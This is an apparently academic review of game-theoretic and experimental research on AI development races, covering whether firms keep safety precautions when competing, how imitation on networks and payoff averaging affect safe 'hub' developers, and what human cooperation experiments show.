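Suppose both firms have agreed, at least tacitly, to keep pace with the threshold, and one secretly starts to race. By the time its rival notices, the cheat has a lead of $(1-g)L$. The rival can start racing too, but it can't close the gap because both firms are now moving at full speed. The cheat earns higher profits until a disaster happens, and a longer detection lag makes cheating more rewarding.

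With the same values as before and a constant hazard of 0.9, the longest lag that restraint can survive is about 0.61 of the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. A firm that cheated for that long would gain a lead of about 0.3. If the hazard is below the lower boundary, joint restraint fails at any lag. If it is at or above the upper boundary, restraint can survive any lag, because slowing down is worthwhile even against a rival who races.

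Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from revealing internal progress early, for example to an outside evaluator who works inside the company, because firms in their model can use the information to catch cheating and respond. Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information, but their teams learn about fixed capabilities just before making a single choice, so they can only use the knowledge to adjust how much risk to take. Publishing a ranking of developers is a different policy from monitoring compliance with an agreement, and the case for one doesn't carry over to the other. A monitor who reported only whether each firm was keeping to the agreed pace might provide most of the benefit without telling close rivals exactly how close they were.

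### Adding a capability gap to an imitation model

It is hard to find an evolutionary model in which some developers stay more capable than others. Emery-Xu and colleagues call a 2020 model by Naudé and Dimitri evolutionary, but Bova and colleagues describe it as a bidding contest with no discussion of safety.

A rough calculation shows why imitation might change the results. It uses Han and colleagues' short race with a disaster probability of 0.5, but gives one developer a head start, so that the leader needs 80 steps instead of 100. If both are safe, the leader wins and earns about 126 a round, while the trailing developer earns 1. By skipping precautions, the trailing developer can finish in 67 rounds, beat the safe leader and earn 75.6. The leader does better to stay safe if its rival does, since skipping precautions would cut its payoff to about 94. The trailing developer therefore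 has the incentive to skip precautions first. That incentive disappears if the leader needs fewer than 67 steps, because an unsafe rival then can't catch a safe leader.

This agrees with the equilibrium models until developers start copying each other. A safe leader that loses to an unsafe rival copies the rival's strategy and wins the next race, earning about 94 while the trailing developer earns 0.75. The trailing developer would now earn 1.8 if it went back to being safe, but its rival is unsafe and earns far more, so it has no safe developer to imitate. The leader earns that much mostly because of its head start, which a developer that judges strategies only by their payoffs can't recognize.

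When developers imitate one another, a capable leader might influence the others much as a hub does, whether or not its strategy would work for them. If developers copied only rivals of similar capability, that effect would disappear, and trailing developers could then learn from one another that cutting corners no longer benefited them.

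## Does the advantage of hubs depend on how payoffs and imitation are modelled?

Cimpeanu and colleagues measure a developer's success by its total payoff from all its races, so a safe hub can attract followers even when it earns less per race than they do. If developers compared average payoffs per race instead, hubs would lose most of this influence. The result also depends on how developers copy each other, whether they respond to what their rivals do, and who suffers in a disaster.

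### Total income or income per race

The examples use the short race with a disaster probability of 0.5, unless stated otherwise, and assume that a hub's neighbours have no other rivals. A safe hub with nine safe neighbours and one unsafe neighbour earns 460.8 in total. The unsafe neighbour earns 75.6, so it copies the hub when developers compare total payoffs. When they compare payoffs per race, the hub copies the neighbour, because the hub earns only 46.1 per race.

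| Comparison | Safe developer's total | Unsafe developer's total | Safe developer's average | Unsafe developer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe hub and its one unsafe neighbour | 460.8 | 75.6 | 46.1 | 75.6 |
| Two linked hubs, each with ten neighbours who have copied it | 511.8 | 458.1 | 46.5 | 41.6 |

Averaging payoffs over races doesn't change which of the two linked hubs does better, because they have the same number of rivals. An unsafe hub would still copy the safe one. But after becoming safe, it would average 6.3 per race while its unsafe neighbours earned 75.6, so it would almost certainly switch back as soon as it compared itself with one of them.

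A safe developer's average payoff can never exceed 51. An unsafe developer with one safe and one unsafe rival averages 56.9, so it would rarely copy even a very successful safe hub. This matters because about half the developers on these scale-free networks have only two rivals. Committing the hub to safety wouldn't help either, since its neighbours would still have no reason to copy it. Cimpeanu and colleagues report no simulations of committed hubs with averaged payoffs.

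They did test averaged payoffs without committed developers, and the results were close to those for well-mixed populations and lattices. A slight improvement remained in the early dilemma region. The improvement may come from the upper end of that region, because the safe hub in the example earns more per race than its unsafe neighbour when the probability of disaster is above about 0.7.

In part of the late regime where safety would have been better, averaging payoffs led to more unsafe development than in either the well-mixed population or the lattice. Cimpeanu and colleagues don't explain this. One possible reason is that averaging shrinks payoff differences that are already small in a long race, which makes copying more random. In the earlier long-race example, a safe hub copied a linked unsafe hub about 59 per cent of the time, but with averaged payoffs the figure is 51 per cent. Nearly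 random copying could allow unsafe development to persist where stronger selection would remove it.

Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco had already found in 2006 that averaging payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma undermines the cooperation that unequal networks otherwise support. In *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007) moved gradually from summed to averaged payoffs. The advantage of scale-free networks shrank steadily until cooperation was no more common than on networks where everyone has the same number of links. Strategies generally spread from well-connected players to less connected ones, but this direction reversed sharply once payoffs were fully averaged.

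Averaging payoffs changes how costs compare with benefits, as *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogeneous Structures* illustrates with a star of one hub and $N$ leaves. A cooperating leaf always pays the full cost $c$, but it adds $b$ to the hub's score when payoffs are summed and only $b/N$ when they are averaged. In the AI race, one more safe neighbour raises the score of a safe hub with ten rivals by 49.2 when payoffs are summed but by only 4.9 when they are averaged. With averaging, the hub therefore gains much less when its neighbours copy its safe behaviour.

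The difference in cooperation between summed and averaged payoffs also depends on the number of links. *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014), which starts with only a few cooperators, found that adding links reduced cooperation with summed payoffs and increased it with averaged ones, so the gap narrowed. Cimpeanu and colleagues used an average of four links per developer, and future work could test whether the choice of payoff matters less in a denser AI race.

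Summing payoffs is closer to a real AI market if each new market adds income without reducing what a company earns elsewhere. This might be true of a general-purpose model, which a company can sell in several markets once it has paid to train it. Averaging is closer if work in each market needs the same engineers and computing power, so that entering one slows progress in the others.

The advantage of hubs also depends on what imitators compare. A start-up might copy the rival with the largest profits, while an investor who compares returns on capital might favour a smaller company that earns more in each market. Cimpeanu and colleagues give no data on which comparison AI developers make. If developers use a mixture of the two, the gradual decline that Szolnoki and colleagues found suggests that hubs would keep some of their advantage.

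Whether payoffs are summed or averaged could also change whom a regulator should punish. In *Optimal distribution of incentives for public cooperation in heterogeneous interaction environments*, Chen and Perc (2014) studied a shared-project game on a scale-free network with a limited budget for fines. When contributions were productive enough, the best policy with summed payoffs was to fine well-connected defectors more heavily. With averaged payoffs, it was better to fine defectors with few links more heavily, because defection otherwise spread from the many poorly connected players. When contributions were less productive, equal treatment worked best with either kind of payoff.

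### Costs that grow with the number of rivals

Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that averaging could represent a cost of maintaining links. *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* (Masuda, 2007) modelled such a cost directly by subtracting a fixed amount $h$ from a player's payoff for every link. The simulations compared scale-free networks with random networks on which every player had the same number of links. Both had 5,000 players with an average of eight links each.

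The cost doesn't change the choice between cooperating and defecting, because it reduces a player's payoff by the same amount either way. It also makes no difference when everyone has the same number of links, but on a scale-free network it reduces hubs' payoffs the most. With two cooperators earning 1 each before the cost, Masuda found that hubs stopped leading once $h$ reached about 0.24. Above that, players with more links earned less and changed strategy more often. At $h = 1$, scale-free networks had lost their advantage entirely.

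A similar cost would weaken safe hubs in the AI race. Without it, a safe hub with ten neighbours earns more than its unsafe neighbours once two of the ten are safe. If each link costs 12.75, a quarter of what a developer earns in a race between two safe rivals, the hub needs four safe neighbours. If the cost is above about 21, even five are too few. A hub with ten neighbours would typically start the simulations with five safe ones, so many hubs would fail to spread safety from the beginning.

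Long races are even more sensitive to a cost per link, because two safe rivals earn only about 1 each per round. A cost of 1 per link would cancel the income of a safe hub whose rivals are all safe, however many rivals it has.

In a real market, the costs of competing could include hiring sales staff, adapting products for new customers and meeting local rules. The AI race model includes only the cost of safety. Even a safe developer that loses the prize earns something from each short race, so entering another market never reduces its total income. This assumption would not fit a company that loses money in some of its markets.

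### Other ways of copying

Cimpeanu and colleagues got similar results when all developers updated at once instead of one at a time, but they kept the same copying formula and intensity of selection. An online textbook chapter, *Other ways of computing payoffs and other decision rules*, provides code for checking the prisoner's dilemma results against six copying rules. Two of these rules show what could change in the AI race model.

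Under the "best neighbour" rule, a player looks at itself and all its neighbours and adopts the strategy of the highest earner. In the AI simulations, where developers look at one random neighbour, a hub that has just become safe by copying a linked safe hub would probably switch back, because its ten unsafe neighbours each earn slightly more than it does. Under the best-neighbour rule it stays safe, because the other safe hub, which now earns 561, is its highest-earning neighbour. Its unsafe neighbours still earn more than it does and stay unsafe, so the hubs could become safe without their followers.

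Under "imitate if better", a player looks at one random neighbour and never copies one that earns less. When a hub committed to safety earns less than its neighbours, they start to follow it only after one of them copies it by mistake. This rule prevents that mistake, so it would remove part of the benefit of committing such a hub to safety.

Some randomness in copying can therefore help. With an intensity of selection of 0.1 instead of 1, an unsafe neighbour would copy the committed hub about a third of the time, while an unsafe hub would still copy the more successful safe hub in the table more than 99 per cent of the time. At 0.01, the unsafe hub would do so only 63 per cent of the time, and the hubs' influence becomes much less reliable. The choice between total and average payoffs still matters when selection is very weak. *Public goods games on any population structure* (2024) points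 out that the two are equivalent in that limit only when everyone has the same number of links.

Copying alone also can't bring back a strategy that has disappeared. According to the review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, any finite population that only imitates eventually ends up with a single strategy. Random exploration prevents this, but in a short race it could favour unsafe development. If a safe hub with ten safe neighbours randomly turns unsafe, its payoff rises from 510 to 756 and the neighbours copy it. An unsafe hub with ten unsafe neighbours that randomly turns safe earns only 18 and soon switches back. A link to another safe hub could help reverse the spread of unsafe development.

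AI companies can follow several prominent rivals at once, which makes the best-neighbour rule plausible. But they may misjudge why a rival succeeds, or change their safety policy because of a new chief executive or investor. A realistic rule would probably combine careful comparison, mistakes and changes unrelated to rivals' success.

### When companies copy developers they don't compete with

An unsafe hub in the AI simulations loses income because the developers who copy it are also its rivals. If its ten rivals copied other developers instead and stayed safe, it would keep earning 756. Developers elsewhere could still copy the successful hub and spread unsafe development further.

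Hisashi Ohtsuki, Martin Nowak and Jorge Pacheco separated the two networks in a 2007 paper, *Breaking the symmetry between interaction and replacement in evolutionary dynamics on graphs*. The method in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* also allows for this, and shows how much it can matter when a cooperator pays $c$ to give each rival $b$. Suppose everyone has $k_r$ rivals and $k_c$ players it can copy, and $k_o$ players belong to both groups. In a large population with death-birth updating and weak selection, cooperation is favoured when

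$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{k_r k_c}{k_o}.$$

If each player has four rivals and copies only those four, the benefit must be more than four times the cost for cooperators to do well. If only two of the four players it can copy are also its rivals, the benefit must be more than eight times the cost. If none are, no benefit is large enough. Cooperators do well only when their help reaches players who are likely to share their strategy, and less overlap means that more of this help goes to players who don't share it.

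These ratios don't apply directly to the AI race, which has different payoffs, but the same loss of feedback could weaken hubs there. A medical AI start-up might copy the practices of a large chatbot company without competing with it. Companies can also learn from published research and from staff who change jobs. A map of who competes with whom would then be a poor guide to whose safety practices are likely to spread.

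### Developers who respond to their rivals

The network simulations leave out the conditional strategy, in which a developer copies its rival's last choice. Including it would do little to restrain an unsafe hub in a short race. Under Han and colleagues' payoffs, an unsafe developer gets slightly ahead in the first round, and that lead wins it the whole prize even though its conditional rival skips precautions from then on. An unsafe hub would earn about 757 against ten conditional rivals, almost the same as the 756 it earns against ten that always stay safe. Retaliation would hurt the hub much more if developers who finished almost together split the prize.

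In a long race with no detection, Han and colleagues' formulas imply that the conditional strategy has the advantage over unsafe development once the disaster probability exceeds 0.25, compared with 0.64 for developers who are always safe. But Han and colleagues assume that a conditional developer facing an unsafe rival bears no disaster risk, even though it skips precautions in every round but the first. If it faced the same risk as its rival, the conditional strategy's threshold would be 0.5, which is also where safety becomes best for the developers as a group.

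In a network, a developer has to decide how to respond to several rivals at once. If it can adjust its precautions for each product, it can cut corners against one rival and stay careful against another. But a company that sells one AI model in many markets may need a single safety policy for all of them. In Han and colleagues' version for larger groups, a conditional developer stays safe only if everyone in its group was safe in the previous round.

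A developer that responds to any rival's lapse by behaving unsafely itself would do so more often the more rivals it had. If each rival independently takes precautions 95 per cent of the time, a developer with two rivals sees only safe behaviour in about 90 per cent of rounds, while a hub with 30 rivals does so in about 21 per cent. The hub would therefore be unsafe most of the time, and every rival would see it. A hub that responded only when most rivals were unsafe might be safe much more often, but simulations would have to show whether it could also deter rivals from unsafe behaviour.

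### A disaster that harms other developers

The case for hubs also assumes that a disaster harms only the developer who skips precautions. Han and colleagues tested a shared disaster only in well-mixed populations, and there doesn't seem to be a published network version.

In their version, a safe developer can lose only what it earned from racing the unsafe one, so adding this loss to a network model would make almost no difference in a short race. The safe hub's total in the table would fall from 511.8 to 510.9, still well above the unsafe hub's 458.1.

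The effect is much larger if a disaster also destroys what neighbouring developers earn in their other races. Suppose each unsafe neighbour has an independent 50 per cent chance of wiping out all the hub's income. A safe hub with eight safe neighbours and two unsafe ones would then expect to earn about 103, enough to encourage the unsafe ones to imitate it. With seven safe neighbours and three unsafe ones, it would expect to earn only 45, less than the 75.6 each unsafe neighbour earns. The hub would need eight safe neighbours instead of two, because having many rivals now exposes it to more disasters.

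What if a disaster destroys everyone's earnings? Let $v$ be the chance that no disaster happens. Every developer's expected payoff is multiplied by the same $v$, whether or not it took precautions. The safe hub in the table then expects $511.8v$. The unsafe hub expects $916.2v$, because it no longer bears an extra risk of its own. Ignoring market income as before, the condition for a safe hub with $n$ other neighbours to do better than a linked unsafe one becomes

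$$n > s(n+2).$$

If a disaster hits all developers equally, safe hubs lose their advantage at every level of risk, even when disaster is almost certain, because unsafe development is faster ($s > 1$). Imitators compare developers with one another, so a shared loss gives them no reason to copy the safe ones. Developers in the equilibrium models have some reason to be careful about a shared disaster because they consider how their own choices affect the risk.

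Real AI failures could fit any of these cases. A faulty product might hurt mainly the company that sold it, a scandal at one company might drive customers away from its competitors too, and a catastrophe could harm everyone. The network results are most relevant to the faulty product. Han and colleagues suggest that holding unsafe developers responsible for the damage would limit unsafe behaviour, at least in long races. On a network, liability could matter in short races too, because it would restore the private loss that lets safe hubs outperform unsafe ones. This could work only if the company survived the disaster and could pay.

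## Do people on networks behave as the models assume?

In the AI race models, hubs lead a network because developers compare payoffs and copy whoever earns more. Experimenters have tested that assumption by having people play a prisoner's dilemma or a shared-project game with "neighbours" they know only through a screen. In most of these experiments, the network made no difference to how much people cooperated, and hubs brought no benefit in a large test of unequal connections. Fixed networks helped cooperation in one set of experiments, where cooperation was worth a lot compared with its cost.

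### Lattices and online groups

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues put 400 biology students into groups of 16. Each group played 25 rounds on a four-by-four lattice whose edges joined up, so everyone had four neighbours. In each round, players chose to cooperate or defect, and their choice applied to all four neighbours. Two cooperators earned 30 cents each and two defectors 10 cents each, while a defector facing a cooperator earned 40 cents and the cooperator earned nothing. After each round, players saw what their neighbours had chosen and earned. Players in fifteen groups kept the same neighbours throughout, while those in the other ten got new ones every round.

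Cooperation started at about 70 per cent in both treatments and declined in both, with no significant difference between them. The fixed neighbours should have produced more cooperation if cooperators survive by grouping together, but stable groups of cooperators never formed.

One reason is that people often switched between cooperating and defecting without any visible cause. A cooperator whose four neighbours all cooperated defected in the next round 28 per cent of the time, though there were only 45 such cases, and a defector surrounded by defectors started cooperating 25 per cent of the time. When Traulsen and colleagues simulated imitation with this much random switching, keeping neighbours fixed gave almost the same result as shuffling them. The AI race simulations of Cimpeanu and colleagues have no random switching.

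Sixteen players leave little room for groups to form, so *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010) used a 13-by-13 lattice with 169 students in Madrid, each with eight neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and nobody earned anything from a defector. The same students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, 60 with new neighbours every round, and 58 with fixed neighbours again. Cooperation began above 50 per cent and took about 25 rounds to fall to roughly the level of the shuffled rounds, which stayed near 20 per cent. Using the same payoffs and lattice, Grujić and colleagues also simulated Nowak and May's rule, under which everyone copies the highest earner nearby. Cooperation in the simulations either died out or became nearly universal, and neither outcome resembled the students' behaviour.

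Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, recruited people online for a shared-project game with 24 players. Average contributions did not differ significantly across five networks, which ranged from separate, fully connected groups to a random network in which every player had the same number of links. Suri and Watts then added artificial players who always contributed everything or always contributed nothing, much like the committed developers in the AI race model. People responded to what their neighbours gave, but the artificial players' generosity did not spread through the network.

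### A test with hubs

Everyone on all these networks had the same number of neighbours. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared an equal network with an unequal one, using 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools in Aragón, Spain. They placed 625 students on a 25-by-25 lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 on a network where students had between 2 and 16 neighbours. The payoffs were again 7, 10 and 0, this time in an experimental currency. Both groups played at the same time, for 51 rounds with fixed neighbours and then 59 with shuffled ones.

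Cooperation was nearly the same on both networks throughout, falling from about 60 per cent to 40 per cent and then slowly to about 30 per cent. Simulations of imitation had suggested that it would be much higher on the unequal network. Well-connected students did not cooperate noticeably more or less than others, though there were too few of them for a precise estimate.

This experiment is a weaker test of the hub mechanism because the students' screens showed each neighbour's payoff per link, not its total. A cooperator with 16 cooperating neighbours earned 112 in a round, but those neighbours saw a 7, whereas a defector with two cooperating neighbours earned only 20 and they saw a 10. In the simulations of Cimpeanu and colleagues, averaging payoffs in this way removed nearly all the benefit of hubs. Even a student who copied the neighbour with the highest displayed payoff would therefore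 have had little reason to follow a cooperating hub.

The students don't seem to have copied the highest number anyway. The payoff differences they saw did not predict whether they cooperated next.

### Copying conduct or copying success

Students in the Madrid experiment responded to what they and their neighbours had just done, rather than to payoffs. Those who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again the more of their neighbours had cooperated. In the final phase, they were more likely than not to cooperate again if at least three of their eight neighbours had. Students who had just defected rarely cooperated in the next round, and became slightly less likely to do so as more neighbours cooperated. Grujić and colleagues call this pattern moody conditional cooperation. In the final phase, it described 91 of the 169 students. Another 69 defected always or most of the time, and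 nine cooperated always or most of the time.

The same choices give little evidence that students imitated their most successful neighbours. More than 70 per cent of the choices matched that of the highest earner nearby, but with only two options, many would match by chance. When Grujić and colleagues moved each student's sequence of choices to a random place on the lattice, about as many still matched. In a questionnaire afterwards, nobody claimed to have copied the most successful neighbour.

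This behaviour would explain why the network hardly matters. In the models, the network helps cooperators mainly by raising their earnings, but moody conditional cooperators react to what their neighbours did, regardless of how much those neighbours earned. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) built a model from the observed reactions and found the same level of cooperation on very different networks as in a well-mixed population. The Aragón experiment then confirmed that prediction. *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* reproduces the moody pattern with players who judge their payoffs against an aspiration level instead of comparing themselves with others, and it also found that network structure made no difference.

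Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, tested for imitation more directly by hiding neighbours' payoffs from some players. The 144 participants, mostly students in Brussels, played 50 rounds in groups of 16 on a four-by-four lattice. Five groups saw what their neighbours chose and earned, and four saw only their neighbours' choices. Cooperation followed a similar overall pattern in both treatments, starting near 50 per cent and dropping to about 30 per cent within about ten rounds.

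The two treatments differed in when people switched. In Grujić and Lenaerts's regression, players who earned as much as their neighbours switched about 29 per cent of the time in either treatment. The most anyone could earn in a round was 24 points. Players who were 10 points behind switched about 35 per cent of the time if they could not see payoffs and 44 per cent if they could. So people responded to others' success, but weakly. In a short AI race simulation, a developer that far behind would switch almost every time.

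The regression treats the 7,200 choices as independent, although they came from only nine groups whose members kept reacting to one another, so the effect looks more certain than it is. In an earlier study, *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the choices of the 400 biology students and found even weaker evidence of imitation, which Grujić and Lenaerts describe as borderline.

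Even if people do imitate success, imitation doesn't necessarily help cooperation. In Brussels, defectors earned significantly more than cooperators, so showing people their neighbours' earnings mostly gave them a reason to defect.

Another regression from the same experiment gives a rough estimate of how much a committed safe hub would influence followers like these. One more cooperating neighbour raised a player's chance of cooperating in the next round by 2.7 percentage points, while the player's own previous cooperation raised it by 35 points. If the neighbour always cooperates, its effect builds up over several rounds to about 4 points. A hub with 70 followers would therefore gain about three extra cooperators. In the long-race simulations of Cimpeanu and colleagues, by contrast, one committed hub usually converted all 1,000 developers. The estimate assumes that a hub influences its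 followers no more than any other neighbour does, which might be wrong if people pay special attention to a market leader.

In some experiments, people play rival firms that choose how much to produce, which is closer to the situation of real companies. According to Grujić and Lenaerts, Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2007) found that people imitated when they learned how well their direct competitors had done, and more strongly the further behind they were. Learning about firms they didn't compete with had no comparable effect. This supports the assumption that developers copy those they race against. Other market experiments have given conflicting results on whether people imitate at all.

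### Where fixed networks did help

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) suspected that earlier experiments had failed because cooperation brought too little benefit relative to its cost. Few of those experiments had met the benefit-cost rule, which requires the ratio of benefit to cost to exceed the number of neighbours.

In their first experiment, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds on rings of about eight people. Each player had two neighbours, and the benefit of cooperating was six times the cost. Cooperation stayed high among students who kept their places on the ring and declined among those whose places changed every round.

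Their second experiment used 1,163 online workers on rings of about 24 people, for 15 rounds. The researchers varied the number of neighbours and the benefit-cost ratio separately, setting each to 2, 4 or 6. After the first few rounds, cooperation held steady in the three combinations where the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours, and kept falling in the other six, including those where the two were equal. Cooperators ended up next to other cooperators only where the ratio was higher, and there they earned about as much as defectors. When the researchers shuffled the neighbours, cooperation declined even at favourable ratios.

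Not every prisoner's dilemma has a single benefit and cost. For the others, Rand and colleagues replace the ratio with

$$\frac{R+T-S-P}{P+T-R-S},$$

where $R$ is the payoff to each of two cooperators, $P$ is the payoff to each of two defectors, and $T$ and $S$ are the payoffs to a defector and a cooperator who meet. If cooperating simply means paying $c$ to give $b$, this equals $b/c$.

| Experiment | Ratio | Neighbours | Result with fixed neighbours |
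|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 3 | 4 | Cooperation declined |
| Grujić and colleagues | 5.67 | 8 | Cooperation declined |
| Suri and Watts | 2.67 | 5 | No difference between networks |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 5.67 | 4 | Cooperation declined |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, unequal network | 5.67 | 3.13 on average | Cooperation declined |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 5 | 4 | Cooperation declined |
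| Rand and colleagues, online | 2, 4 or 6 | 2, 4 or 6 | Stable where the ratio was larger |

The condition accounts for the failures in the first three rows but not for the next three. Rand and colleagues point out that the Aragón experiment ran each network only once, yielding only two independent observations, and they suggest that high-school students may experiment more than adults. Grujić and Lenaerts chose their payoffs to meet the condition. They expected 45 to 60 per cent of choices to be cooperative, observed 30 to 40 per cent, and concluded that the rule may need revising.

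Random switching may explain part of this. It breaks up groups of cooperators, so the ratio has to be higher when people switch more. In the online experiment, cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 5.1 per cent of the time where the condition held. Rand and colleagues calculate that at this rate, a player with four neighbours needs a ratio above 4.99 rather than 4. The ratio in Brussels was 5, so slightly more switching there would have raised the required ratio above the actual one. The problem with this explanation is that the threshold depends partly on the outcome it is supposed to predict, because people switch less when cooperation is going well. Where the condition failed, cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 14.1 per cent of the time.

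It is also unclear whether the network itself produced the stability. People with fixed neighbours meet them repeatedly, so they can reward cooperation and punish defection, which is easier with two neighbours than with eight. Rand and colleagues reply that cooperation declined in earlier experiments that also had fixed neighbours. But most of those experiments had lower ratios or more neighbours, which would also make reciprocity harder. A better test would compare a ring with separate groups, giving everyone the same number of fixed partners in both. Suri and Watts included separate groups, but at a ratio too low for the rule to predict any benefit from a network.

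The rule's success also doesn't show that people copy high earners. When the ratio exceeds the number of neighbours, one cooperating neighbour is enough to cover a cooperator's costs. Rand and colleagues note that people who cooperate as long as they don't lose by it would therefore follow the rule without comparing themselves with anyone. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* (2017) simulates players who learn from experience rather than by imitation, and there too, fixed networks produce more cooperation than shuffled ones only when the ratio is high and neighbours are few.

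The two groups of experiments therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Fixed neighbours promote cooperation when it is very productive and each person has few partners, but have little effect otherwise. The comparison group also matters, because the students in Madrid and Aragón had already played dozens of rounds and were cooperating little when the shuffled phase began. Rand and colleagues used a better design, assigning different people to fixed and shuffled rings.

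In a short AI race with the payoffs of the worked example and a disaster probability of 0.5, the ratio is only about 1.4, and even a developer with two rivals would need more than 2. The ratio passes 2 at a disaster probability of about 0.6 and 4 at about 0.69. On this evidence, a fixed network would help people stay safe only near the top of the dilemma region, where the simulated lattice also had its small effect.

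The positive results also provide no evidence about hubs, because everyone on a ring has the same number of neighbours. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (2024) points out that rings are also unusual because the average distance between players grows in proportion to their number, far faster than in realistic social networks. That paper repeated the comparison with language models as the players and found that fixed neighbours did not stabilise cooperation among them.

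### When people can change their links

People can usually stop dealing with someone who treats them badly, but none of these players could. *Dynamic social networks promote cooperation in experiments with humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) let players make and break links between rounds. The benefit was only twice the cost and players had about three neighbours on average, so the benefit-cost rule predicts that cooperation will fail on a fixed network. It did, and it also failed when players could change links only occasionally. When they could change links often, cooperation stayed high. Players dropped defectors and linked to cooperators, so a defector risked losing its partners.

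*Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), a review, describes a treatment in which 30 per cent of pairs could change their link each round. It attributes the rise in cooperation mainly to defectors becoming willing to try cooperating, even among other defectors, in the hope of attracting partners. Cooperators did not become much more patient with defecting neighbours. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) suggests that the same motive explains why people in changing networks paid little attention to how many of their neighbours cooperated. Selfishness still spread between neighbours, probably because cooperators retaliated.

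*Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* (Shirado, Fu and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on 90 online networks with 1,529 participants, in which cooperation was highest when links changed at an intermediate rate. When links changed too slowly, people kept as many as they could, including links to defectors. The effect also depends on what players are free to change. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, letting players move around a grid did not raise cooperation.

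Cutting links would be a severe punishment in the AI race model. A safe developer that ended a short race against an unsafe rival would hurt its rival badly and lose almost nothing itself. But a link in the model means competition, and a company can't stop a rival from competing with it. Customers, suppliers of computing power, research partners and staff can cut ties with a developer, but the model includes none of them. If they could see which developers were careful, they might do more for safety than imitation among rivals does.

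### Students, online workers and firms

The subjects were mostly students or people recruited online, playing for small sums. The biology students could expect between 10 and 30 euros. The online workers on rings received 3 dollars for taking part and earned an average of 93 cents more from the game. Rand and colleagues cite studies in which online workers behaved much like laboratory subjects playing for about ten times as much. This suggests that a difference of a few dollars doesn't change behaviour, but the studies are weak evidence about decisions worth billions.

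Companies also decide differently from the students, who had 30 seconds per round in Madrid and 20 in Aragón. A developer may take months to change its safety policy and needs several people to agree, so it probably switches at random much less often than a student. Less random switching would make it easier for groups of careful developers to last, and in that respect the experiments may understate how much a network can help them.

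A more important difference is that the players knew exactly what each neighbour had done, whereas a developer often can't tell how careful its rivals are. It can see their products, their customers and sometimes their revenue. Firms might therefore rely on imitating success more than the students did, because that requires information about rivals' income, which is easier to see than the conduct on which conditional cooperation depends. If so, publishing reliable information about safety practices could both inform developers and change how they respond to each other.

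Successful strategies can also spread among firms without managers imitating each other, because investors move money to companies that grow, and companies that keep losing money close or sell themselves to a rival. In the experiments, no student had to leave a game for earning too little. Selection among firms depends on total profits, so it gives the payoff-based models some support that experiments on individual choices can't provide or refute. But it takes much longer than 50 rounds of a game, and in a short race someone might win the prize before selection had much effect.

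The games also differ from an AI race. Cooperators give something directly to their neighbours, and players collect small, certain payoffs each round. Nobody can pull ahead for good, win a large prize or lose everything in a disaster. Fernández Domingos and Han included all three possibilities in their experiment on an AI race, but it had only two players and so no network.

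## Do people cut corners when they fall behind?

Formal models of leaders and followers disagree about when a trailing developer will take safety risks. Fernández Domingos and Han studied this question with people, using a two-player race based on Han and colleagues' game. Players often responded to a rival's unsafe move with an unsafe move of their own, but the effect of being behind was uncertain and depended on what the player had just done. The paper's conclusion that falling behind drives unsafe development is therefore stronger than its data support.

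### The race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online and paired them, with each player representing a company. In every round, both players chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. They earned 1 point each if both chose the safe move and 2 each if both chose the unsafe one. If only one chose the unsafe move, that player earned 2.4 points and the other 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and after each later one, so the average length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

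Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their points from the race. A winner who had chosen the unsafe option in every round had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of a setback, depending on the treatment. A winner who had chosen it in half the rounds faced half that risk. Players could see both sides' last moves, progress and accumulated risk. The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards.

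### The planned tests

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their predictions. They expected people to act more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices in the race. Neither prediction held. They measured attitudes to risk by asking participants to choose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70.

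The table compares how often people were unsafe with what two players who never changed strategy could expect to earn.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe moves observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 56.4% |

When the risk is 10 per cent, being unsafe gives a player a higher payoff whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 per cent, a player choosing only between being safe and being unsafe does best by matching the rival. People in the two higher-risk treatments therefore faced a similar choice, which may be why they behaved alike. The samples are small, so a true difference of about six percentage points in either direction is still plausible.

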